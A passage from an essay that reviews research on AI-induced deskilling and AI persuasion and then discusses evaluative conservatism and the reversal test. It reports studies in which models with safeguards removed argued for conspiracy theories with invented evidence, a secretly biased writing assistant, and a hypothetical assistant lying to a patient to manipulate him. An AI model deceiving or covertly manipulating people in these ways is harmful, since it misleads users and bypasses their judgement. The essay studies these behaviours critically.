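| Experiment | People compared | Unaided score after using AI | Unaided score of the comparison group | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chat | Nearly 1,000 across three groups | 27% | 32% | 0.2 |
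| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | The same | 32% | 32% | 0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

The smallest experiment found the largest gap, and an even smaller pilot by Shen and Tamkin, with 20 people, found a gap of 1.7. Small experiments can reliably detect only large effects, so the ones that report a clear result tend to exaggerate it. The two largest experiments found that the harm from a program that gives answers was about 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.2 puts the average AI user level with the 42nd person from the bottom in a comparison group of 100, instead of the 50th, while a gap of 0.74 would put her level with the 23rd. The experiments used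 different tasks, so the true effects may differ too, but 0.2 seems the safer guess for brief use.

### Experienced doctors

None of these experiments followed an established skill over months of AI use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, came closer. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

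The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

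They also point out that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the later patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, as usually happens when good luck has contributed to a high figure.

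Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with the 28.4% doctors had found alone before the system arrived. If we took these rates at face value, the break-even calculation would imply that the clinics should never have adopted AI, however reliable it was. But randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so a change in the patients may better explain the lower rate. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that the trials overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors who regularly use it may do worse than usual when the trial has them work without it. The difference between the two rates could also have been chance.

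The fall was 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, which could have been chance, and 15.1 points among the five women. It isn't obvious why AI would affect women so much more, and with only five of them, one or two unusual cases could account for much of the result. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed, so the lost detections may have been mostly of less dangerous growths.

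*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study, found no such fall. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% after it. But the three with the lowest rates at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase, which pushed the average up. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the less experienced group's final rate was about the same as its first, so these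 doctors had apparently neither lost skill by using AI nor learned from it.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor might pay less attention in the months when AI usually helps her watch the screen, and recover once she knows she is on her own. Pedersen and colleagues suggest something like this, but they didn't test their doctors without AI during the months when it was in use, so they can't show that any skill had declined and recovered.

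The Norwegian results are also too imprecise to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. By the final phase, the less experienced group had about 17 more months of practice examining patients and was seeing older patients, who have more polyps. Either change could have hidden a loss. The measure also ignores very small polyps, so it would miss a decline in doctors' ability to spot them.

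*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Confident claims that AI is deskilling doctors therefore depend heavily on data from 19 people over about six months.

### What people report about themselves

Repeated surveys could in principle follow many more people for longer. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, questioned students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and 95% of answers to the easiest were right, compared with 48% for the hardest.

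These scores don't show that anyone's ability declined. Scores would fall from easier problems to harder ones with or without AI, and participants were free to use ChatGPT. The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom took part only once, and there was no comparison group. Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot and accept that it can't establish causes. Their most interesting finding is that participants remained confident that their answers to the harder problems were right but became less confident that they could prove it. That would matter to anyone whose job is to check an AI's work.

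Comparing coursework scores with exam scores also fails to isolate the effect of AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. But the assignments also had a different format, different timing and lower stakes, so the same students might have done better on them even without AI.

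Asking people whether AI has made them worse is easy but unreliable. The Turkish pupils who used the plain chat did not think they had learned less than the others, though they had. Those who used the tutor believed it had improved their exam results, though it hadn't. The programmers judged their own learning more accurately. Those with the assistant rated their learning lower, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. People may also overestimate the harm, as when someone who has read a lot of alarming articles blames AI for ordinary forgetfulness.

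### Specific skills and basic abilities

Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities that contribute to many skills, such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). The psychologists think people who hand a whole task to AI will almost certainly learn the skill less well, or gradually lose it if they had already learned it, because skills depend on practice. Knowledge may suffer similarly. They describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people researched a topic with either AI or a search engine and then wrote advice for a friend. The AI users spent less time learning, learned less, and wrote shorter and less helpful advice.

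Cash and colleagues say that basic abilities may be safer because they hardly respond to practice. When people train on memory or attention tasks, they get better at those tasks but improve little at anything else. If deliberate training barely raises a basic ability, relying on AI may not lower it much either.

That inference has a weakness, because training could fail to raise an ability that years of disuse would lower. Similarly, extra vitamin C does little for a well-fed person, but going months without it causes scurvy. Cash and colleagues mention that schooling, which lasts much longer than any training experiment, is associated with modest changes in basic abilities. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might have a comparable effect.

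Bostrom and Ord applied their reversal test to intelligence, which is much closer to a basic ability than to a skill. None of the experiments above shows that AI lowers intelligence. Someone who thinks it would be terrible for people to become less intelligent can therefore accept, without inconsistency, that some programmers will know less about Trio.

Persistence doesn't fit clearly into either category. If AI made people give up sooner on everything, the harm would extend far beyond the tasks they had handed over, because learning almost anything requires persistence. But Liu and colleagues tested persistence only on the kind of problem participants had just done with AI. Someone who gives up on fractions after having an AI do them may still persist with a crossword. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's willingness to think among the open research questions.

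### What the reversal tests still need

To apply the reversal test to a particular tool, we need to know whether it raises or lowers unaided ability. A program that gives people answers seems to lower what they can do alone shortly afterwards, but not all AI tools have this effect. The Turkish tutor left exam results roughly unchanged, and the Harvard physics tutor that Appiah describes increased learning. Cash and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that people who study AI's output as an example to imitate can later perform better unaided.

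We also need to compare the loss with the gain. In the Turkish experiment, the chat program raised practice scores by 14 points and lowered exam scores by 5. The loss mattered more, because a pupil's answers to practice problems are useful only for learning. At work, the answers themselves are valuable. The programmers who used AI understood noticeably less but were slightly more likely to finish on time. They used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model would probably save more time. It might also reduce learning further, since Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents that need almost no input from them. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how well someone works alone after years with AI, and no experiment has lasted long enough to measure that.

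Nobody has properly tested whether practice restores a skill that AI use has weakened. Researchers would have to test people's unaided skill before they had AI, during the period when they normally used it, and repeatedly after it was taken away. The Polish study did the first two of these, and the Norwegian study tested doctors before AI and after its removal. Cash and colleagues list refresher training, including how often people would need it, as an open question. Recovery time matters to a hospital deciding whether to switch off its AI. If its doctors could recover in two weeks, deskilling would be a minor problem during the transition, but if recovery took five years, the hospital could hardly go back.

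A program's design can change the result. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence of this because the pupils did not choose which program they got, but its conditions were unusual: a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to stop pupils from opening other programs. A pupil at home whose tutor gives only hints can get the answer from another chatbot in seconds. Some volunteers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies broke the rules, which shows how readily people do this. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes will help more than slightly, because the temptation to offload will remain. A more realistic experiment would give people both a tutor and a program that simply answers, let them choose between the two every day, and test them without either a year later.

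## Persuasion and changes in what people believe

Someone who complains that AI systems are too persuasive might be worried about how strongly AI moves people's beliefs, how easily people change their minds, or how accurate their beliefs end up. Each of these parameters can change without the others. If a chatbot became twice as good at arguing for both vaccines and astrology, it would be more persuasive, but it might leave people no better or worse informed on average.

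### How persuasive AI should be

Critics who want AI to be less persuasive should say whether it would be better if AI could not talk anyone out of a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that AI can do this. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of messages. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

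The journal *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening criteria were applied inconsistently in the paper and its analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the main results standing. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the main results in two independent experiments.

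Few critics would want AI to lose its ability to persuade. If they also reject more persuasive AI, they have to explain why the present level is right, but that level keeps changing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The average version moved people's agreement by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with a control group. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, apparently because OpenAI had trained it further. Anyone who thinks AI should be exactly as persuasive as it is today would have to explain what was wrong with the level a few months ago.

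A critic can avoid this problem by answering that less persuasive AI would be better. She might want chatbots to supply sources and leave the arguing to people. This answer passes the reversal test, but she has to accept that some people will go on believing conspiracy theories that an AI could have talked them out of. If she only minds AI that persuades people of falsehoods, her complaint is about accuracy rather than persuasiveness.

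### How easily people should change their minds

Some people would rather make the public harder to persuade than make AI less persuasive. They should say whether people ought to resist good arguments as well. Suppose a conversation with an AI moves a typical person 12 points towards the truth when the AI argues for something true, and 12 points away when it argues for something false. If a fraction *q* of conversations favour the truth, people move an average of 12*q* − 12(1 − *q*), or 24*q* − 12, points towards the truth. They gain 6 points when *q* is three quarters and lose 6 when it is one quarter. Making people half as easy to persuade would reduce both the gain and the loss to 3 points.

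In this simple model, people should be as open to persuasion as possible if most of it leads towards the truth, and as stubborn as possible otherwise. A level in between is never best, so someone who defends the present level needs a further reason, such as the effort of constantly reconsidering one's views. Someone who wants people to become more resistant has an easier case, because she can argue that AI has made misleading arguments easy to produce, so the openness that suited people twenty years ago is now too much.

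People would do better still if they accepted good arguments and rejected bad ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how well people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and a confident wrong answer to the rest.

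People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

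Shaw and Nave add that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If they had used it in the same way, they would have matched the people working alone even with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it.

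In a later experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and found out straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more, and outside a laboratory people often never learn whether an AI's answer was right.

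### Persuasion and accuracy

Hardly anyone thinks that people's beliefs should be less accurate, so there is little status quo bias for the reversal test to detect here. People disagree instead about whether persuasive AI will make beliefs more or less accurate. In the political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence, but the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% with that instruction. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

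The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of fitting so many claims into a conversation. If so, developers could perhaps reduce them without making the model much less persuasive. They would still need a reason to do so, since a campaign that cares only about votes gains nothing from the extra accuracy.

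### The same method for true and false claims

The reversal test compares more of something with less. We can also keep the method of persuasion the same and change whether the claim is true, which side it helps, or whether a human or an AI is making it. If a person's verdict on the persuasion changes, she should be able to say why.

Suppose she approves of the AI that argued people out of conspiracy theories because it gave them reasons and let them decide for themselves. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used the same kind of conversation to argue for conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o,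 and belief changed by these amounts on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the model was free to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for the theory as against it. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and the AI that made them as more collaborative. A conversation can therefore feel like an exchange of reasons even when the AI has invented the evidence. Someone who approves of the debunking AI needs to add that what it said was true, because its method alone doesn't distinguish it from the AI that argued for the theory.

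Arguing for the truth had some advantages, though. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The fourth experiment asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it had little effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

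Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. This was partly because in 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a rule against false statements is not enough to make persuasion honest. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Models from three other companies usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false.

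People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. This is a problem for general warnings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read such a warning before an AI tried to change their views. If a warning works by lowering trust in everything an AI says, it could also stop the AI from correcting a false belief. To find out, researchers would have to give the same warning before true arguments and before false ones.

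### One's own side and the other side

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI discuss the 2020 American election with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims that it was fraudulent. The conversations reduced their confidence in those claims, most of all among those who had been surest. A Democrat who welcomes this result should ask whether she would also welcome the same AI arguing against false beliefs popular among Democrats. If she would, she can say that she cares about whether the claims are true and not about who benefits.

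That answer doesn't work for questions of value. Suppose she also approves when a chatbot persuades her neighbour to support a carbon tax. Someone else with the same facts may oppose the tax because he cares more about low fuel prices, and checking the facts can't settle which of them is right. If she would call it manipulation when the chatbot used equally honest arguments to persuade the neighbour to oppose the tax, she is judging the method by whether it helps her side. This would be bias, but not status quo bias, since she may want a great deal to change.

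The experiments give neither side much reason to think its beliefs are safe from AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between people's politics and how easily the AI persuaded them about conspiracy theories. In the British political experiments, which included both liberal and conservative positions, people who disagreed at the start moved about 15 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They had more room to move, but one might also expect them to resist most.

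Giving both sides the same AI might not make the contest fair either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. If every campaign used a model that readily argued for lower taxes but refused to argue for higher ones, the campaigns would have equal access, yet the company that built the model would have great influence over the result.

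### Human and AI persuaders

A person who objects to an AI's arguments should also consider whether she would object if a human had made them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the two in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy. Their human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans:

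| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was as persuasive as debaters whom the researchers had coached using the AI that beat them. Someone who accepts a skilled debater but rejects this slower AI can't base her objection on how persuasive it is. If she only dislikes hearing arguments from a machine, that may be status quo bias, since she is used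 to hearing them from people.

The comparison between a human and an AI also fails because an AI can hold far more conversations. Each canvasser had held about 10,000 in their career by then. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users discussed politics with it in a given week, it would have 1.2 million such conversations, as many as 120 of those canvassers combined. At that scale, even small effects could matter. Five to ten months after the experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but 1.9 points could decide a close election. People who use a chatbot every day might also hear its arguments many times.

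On the other hand, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. People may not otherwise choose to spend that long debating policy with a chatbot. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) notes that research on AI persuasion has concentrated on models instructed to persuade and has neglected ordinary conversations. Those experiments may overstate the influence of a chatbot that is only answering questions, though its users may also be less on their guard.

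AI could also use personal data to persuade people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people hold short live debates against a human or GPT-4. Some of these opponents had personal information about the person they were debating. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had this information. Without it, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The larger experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average, and Hopkins and colleagues found that appealing to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. Personal data therefore seems to matter less than many people fear. But these experiments gave the AI only a little information about each person, and an assistant that has read someone's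 messages for years might use personal data much more effectively. A close friend might have as much information, but the assistant is more likely to be run by a company that sells advertising.

The most important difference may be that millions of people talk to the same model. A thousand canvassers might each have a bias that pushes listeners 5 points to the left or to the right. If their biases are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average push across all the listeners will typically be less than 0.2 points. One AI model with the same bias would push everybody 5 points in the same direction. Hospitals that share one AI system have the same problem, because they can all lose it on the same day. Someone can therefore find each conversation with an AI acceptable by the standards we apply to people and still object to their combined effect.

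### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Suppose a man keeps forgetting his blood-pressure pills. His AI assistant tells him a made-up story about a neighbour who missed a week of pills and had a stroke, and he never forgets again. He is healthier, and his belief that the pills matter is true, but many people would still object that the assistant manipulated him, because the lie bypassed his own judgement.

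Bostrom and Ord's tests can miss this objection because they consider only consequences. We could try to fit it into the reversal test by treating the amount of manipulation as the parameter, and the objector would then say that less is always better. She would pass the test, as Sandel may, but she could still be wrong. Comparing humans with AI is more useful. If she would forgive a doctor for the same lie, or has never minded advertisements that work in a similar way, she needs to explain what makes the assistant worse.

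Manipulation can damage autonomy, which *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes as the ability to decide and act according to one's own values. Its two main conditions are *competence*, which requires abilities such as memory, planning, self-control and a sense of when to doubt one's own conclusions, and *authenticity*, which requires that the values behind a decision belong to the person. The lie about the neighbour leaves the man's values alone but interferes with his competence, because he can no longer weigh the real risk. The people whom Shaw and Nave's chatbot misled had a similar problem, because nothing warned them that it was failing and so they couldn't tell when to rely on it.

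A threat to authenticity is harder to notice. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI that secretly favoured one side. Participants tended to take the AI's side, both in their writing and when researchers asked for their opinions afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and only 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a new value fits who they are only if they can become aware that their values have changed. They consider this kind of manipulation especially worrying because people may regain lost competence once the AI is gone, but if their values have shifted, they may no longer know which ones were their own.

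Friends, parents and home towns also change people's values without their noticing, so a critic who worries only about AI should say why its influence is different. Buijsman and colleagues note that ChatGPT tends to reflect American norms, so people elsewhere may be especially likely to absorb values that conflict with their own. By contrast, parents influence only their own children, and different parents pass on different values. Buijsman and colleagues accept that losing the ability to code unaided may be harmless, but they think losing control over one's values is much more serious.

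None of this counts against persuasion itself. If a friend goes through your bank statement with you to show that you can't afford a car, she changes your mind by giving you more evidence to judge by, and you know exactly what changed it. This kind of rational persuasion respects both competence and authenticity, and an AI could do it too. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that people whom an AI had persuaded to doubt a conspiracy theory overwhelmingly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness.

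Such reports are only weak evidence that people were reasoning well, because misleading arguments can produce the same impression. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also made people feel they had learned a lot. The researchers can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. People may be weighing each one, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to them. Or they may assume that a side with so many arguments must be right, which is much less like reasoning.

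If the AI's messages come too fast for people to think, a slower AI would respect their competence more. The evidence that speed has this effect is mixed. Beliefs that people form without much thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' effect, even though the humans wrote less and more slowly. An AI that leaves time for questions may still be better, because a person checking 37 claims in 15 minutes has about 24 seconds for each.

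We can also ask whether a new belief survives when the person learns how she came to hold it. Costello and colleagues came close to testing this. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points lower than at the start. In the fourth experiment, a correction after arguments against the theory left most people's new doubts in place. This fits the view that a belief can survive disclosure if it came from honest persuasion but not if it came from deception. But the corrections also came from an AI, so participants may only have moved towards whatever it had told them last. In a better test, researchers would explain how the AI had tried to persuade participants, give them its sources, and let them check the claims without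 another AI arguing for either side.

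## Whether existing capacities are worth keeping for their own sake

People who answer the reversal test usually explain what the present level of a capacity is good for. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested instead that a valuable thing that already exists deserves some loyalty, so it can be right to keep it even when something equally good or better could replace it. This view is called *evaluative conservatism*, and people of any political party can hold it. If it is correct, someone can reject both a rise and a fall in human intelligence while admitting that a rise would be an improvement.

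### Cohen's reasons for keeping things

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. It adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given.

To see a thing's *particular value* is to care about the thing itself, not only its beauty or usefulness. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from the last of a rare material, then realised he could have used that material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. If beauty were all that mattered, he should destroy *David* and start again. Cohen would say that this treats *David* as a mere container for beauty.

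*Personal value* comes from a thing's relation to someone. A woman may keep her wedding dress even though she could buy a finer one, and the dress doesn't have to be worth much in itself. Cohen felt this way about an old pencil eraser.

Cohen illustrated the idea of accepting what is given by imagining a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones. He called this "a ghastly scenario" and thought there was something repugnant about wanting to control everything. Sandel objects to genetic enhancement on similar grounds, arguing that we should be open to what we did not choose.

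Cohen applied these ideas to human nature. He would not have wanted genetic engineering to remove all our bad features, such as envy, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues think this view avoids a problem for opponents of enhancement, who usually struggle to explain why the traits that evolution happened to give us are special. Cohen didn't need to explain this because, in his view, if we had evolved differently, that other nature would have deserved our loyalty.

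Other considerations can outweigh these reasons, and Cohen held that justice always does. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes an earlier version of the essay in which Cohen declined to say how much weight the reasons should have against considerations other than justice. That makes the view hard to apply to real disputes, where both sides may agree that a loss is regrettable and disagree only about whether the gain justifies the loss.

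### Nebel's defence of some status quo bias

In a 2015 article on status quo bias, Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that the bias is sometimes rational. He starts from the view that all our reasons come from our desires. On this view, a preference may be uninformed or arbitrary, but it is never irrational merely because of what is preferred. Nebel argues that neither criticism succeeds against status quo bias.

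Experiments have found status quo bias even where people seemed to have all the relevant facts about the alternatives, so more information would not always remove it. A critic who stipulates that ideally rational people choose without knowing which option is the status quo is assuming that the status quo is irrelevant, which is what the critic needs to show.

The complaint of arbitrariness fails for a different reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who minds pain on every day except future Tuesdays and would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over a few minutes of slight pain on another day. His preference seems arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays makes pain matter less. But that explanation appeals to facts about what is worth wanting, and a theory based only on desires has no such facts. A critic could instead object that "future Tuesdays" is an artificial category. But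 "what exists now" isn't artificial in the same way, or at least is no more artificial than "what happens to me", and people can rationally care about what happens to them.

Nebel also imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. Many people wouldn't see the fact that the British already drive on the left as a reason to refuse. The best explanation is that driving on the left isn't worth keeping for its own sake, which is again a judgement about value.

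This part of the argument defends status quo bias only weakly, because someone who thinks all reasons come from desires has just as much trouble condemning the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Nebel therefore turns to theories that base reasons on the features of the things we prefer, and asks whether we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist.

In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. The extra animals may well make up for the ones he lost, but the new children, however wonderful, cannot make up for the dead ones. Nebel says Job had reason to prefer that his family be preserved and to regret its replacement. But Job loved his children, and Nebel offers love only as an analogy for the right attitude to valuable things in general. A reader could accept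 Nebel's view about children and still doubt that it extends to statues or skills.

If it does extend that far, it can answer the reversal test. Suppose that life at the present level of some capacity is worth 100, at a slightly higher level 104, and at a slightly lower level 97. Either change would destroy some of people's existing ways of life, and the reason to keep them subtracts 6 from the value of each change. The rise scores 104 − 6 = 98 and the fall 97 − 6 = 91. Both are below 100, so a conservative can reject both changes without thinking that the present level is best. If the rise were worth 115, it would score 109 and she should accept it, so Nebel calls this only a partial rescue from the test.

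The double reversal test can limit how much weight someone gives to keeping existing capacities for their own sake. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a population takes a therapy that raises intelligence to offset a poison in its water supply. When the poison disappears, intelligence starts to rise, and people's ways of life will change much as they would if a healthy population took the therapy. If she would let this happen even if the therapy were a pill that people could simply stop taking, she must think the benefit outweighs her reason for keeping things as they are. To oppose the therapy for the healthy population, she would then have to say that causing such a loss is much worse than allowing it.

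### Which things deserve to be kept

Conservatives disagree about which things deserve this loyalty and why. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, calls Cohen's version *existential* conservatism, because it covers anything that exists and is valuable for its own sake. This seems too broad. A sandcastle may be beautiful, but nobody has a reason to preserve it forever, and a person enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to refuse a slightly better one. Existential conservatism also has trouble with things we have lost. If All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, turned itself into a Christian rock record label, a conservative would surely want the college back, but existential conservatism protects what exists, which would now be the record label.

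The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends *attitudinal* conservatism, the view that we have reason to keep things that we value and that are worth valuing. This view gives us no reason to keep most sandcastles or sensations, because we are not attached to them, but it may give us reason to keep a college that we are still attached to after it has changed. It does not explain why we also seem to have reason to save a great work of art that nobody has yet appreciated, or a wilderness that nobody has seen.

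Nebel prefers *object-affecting* conservatism, which says that we should keep things worth caring about for their own sake when continuing to exist is good for them. This is easy to accept when applied to people. If someone dies and another person comes into existence, the newcomer's happy life does not compensate the one who died. Nebel is inclined to include friendships, ecosystems and works of art as well. On this view, a conversation can end too early, which is bad for it, or reach its natural end, after which nobody has reason to prolong it. But many people will doubt that anything can be good or bad for a conversation, as opposed to the people having it.

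Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a more psychological account. People become attached to familiar things, even ones with little value of their own, and losing them hurts. The attachment outlasts the thing but usually fades, so we may want a lost thing back at first and be content with its replacement twenty years later. On this account, a person's reason to keep something depends largely on how much she or other people would miss it.

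### Whether the principle is just the bias restated

Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen's principle is a product of status quo bias. Cohen denied this, arguing that Bostrom and Ord were discussing only the value of consequences, while the principle concerns how we should treat valuable things. Nebel shares the suspicion and replies that treating things as we should can make an outcome better. But Nebel does not think that being a product of status quo bias discredits the principle, because a bias can be rational if "bias" is defined neutrally.

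The critic can still ask why we should trust the disposition behind the principle. Perhaps people just hate losing things, and philosophers have turned this weakness into a moral reason. Quigley thinks most defenders of conservatism have not answered this worry. If the disposition has no justification, we might do better to train ourselves out of it.

Quigley's own answer develops Cohen's idea of accepting what is given. Someone who was always ready to exchange her husband for a slightly better one would probably be unhappy even if she chose well every time. To be content, people have to stop making such comparisons about much of their lives. This is a good reason to have a conservative disposition, but a weaker reason to reject any particular improvement, since a contented person can accept a hearing aid. It also makes the disposition valuable because it benefits us, which is a move away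 from the idea that existing things are worth keeping for their own sake.

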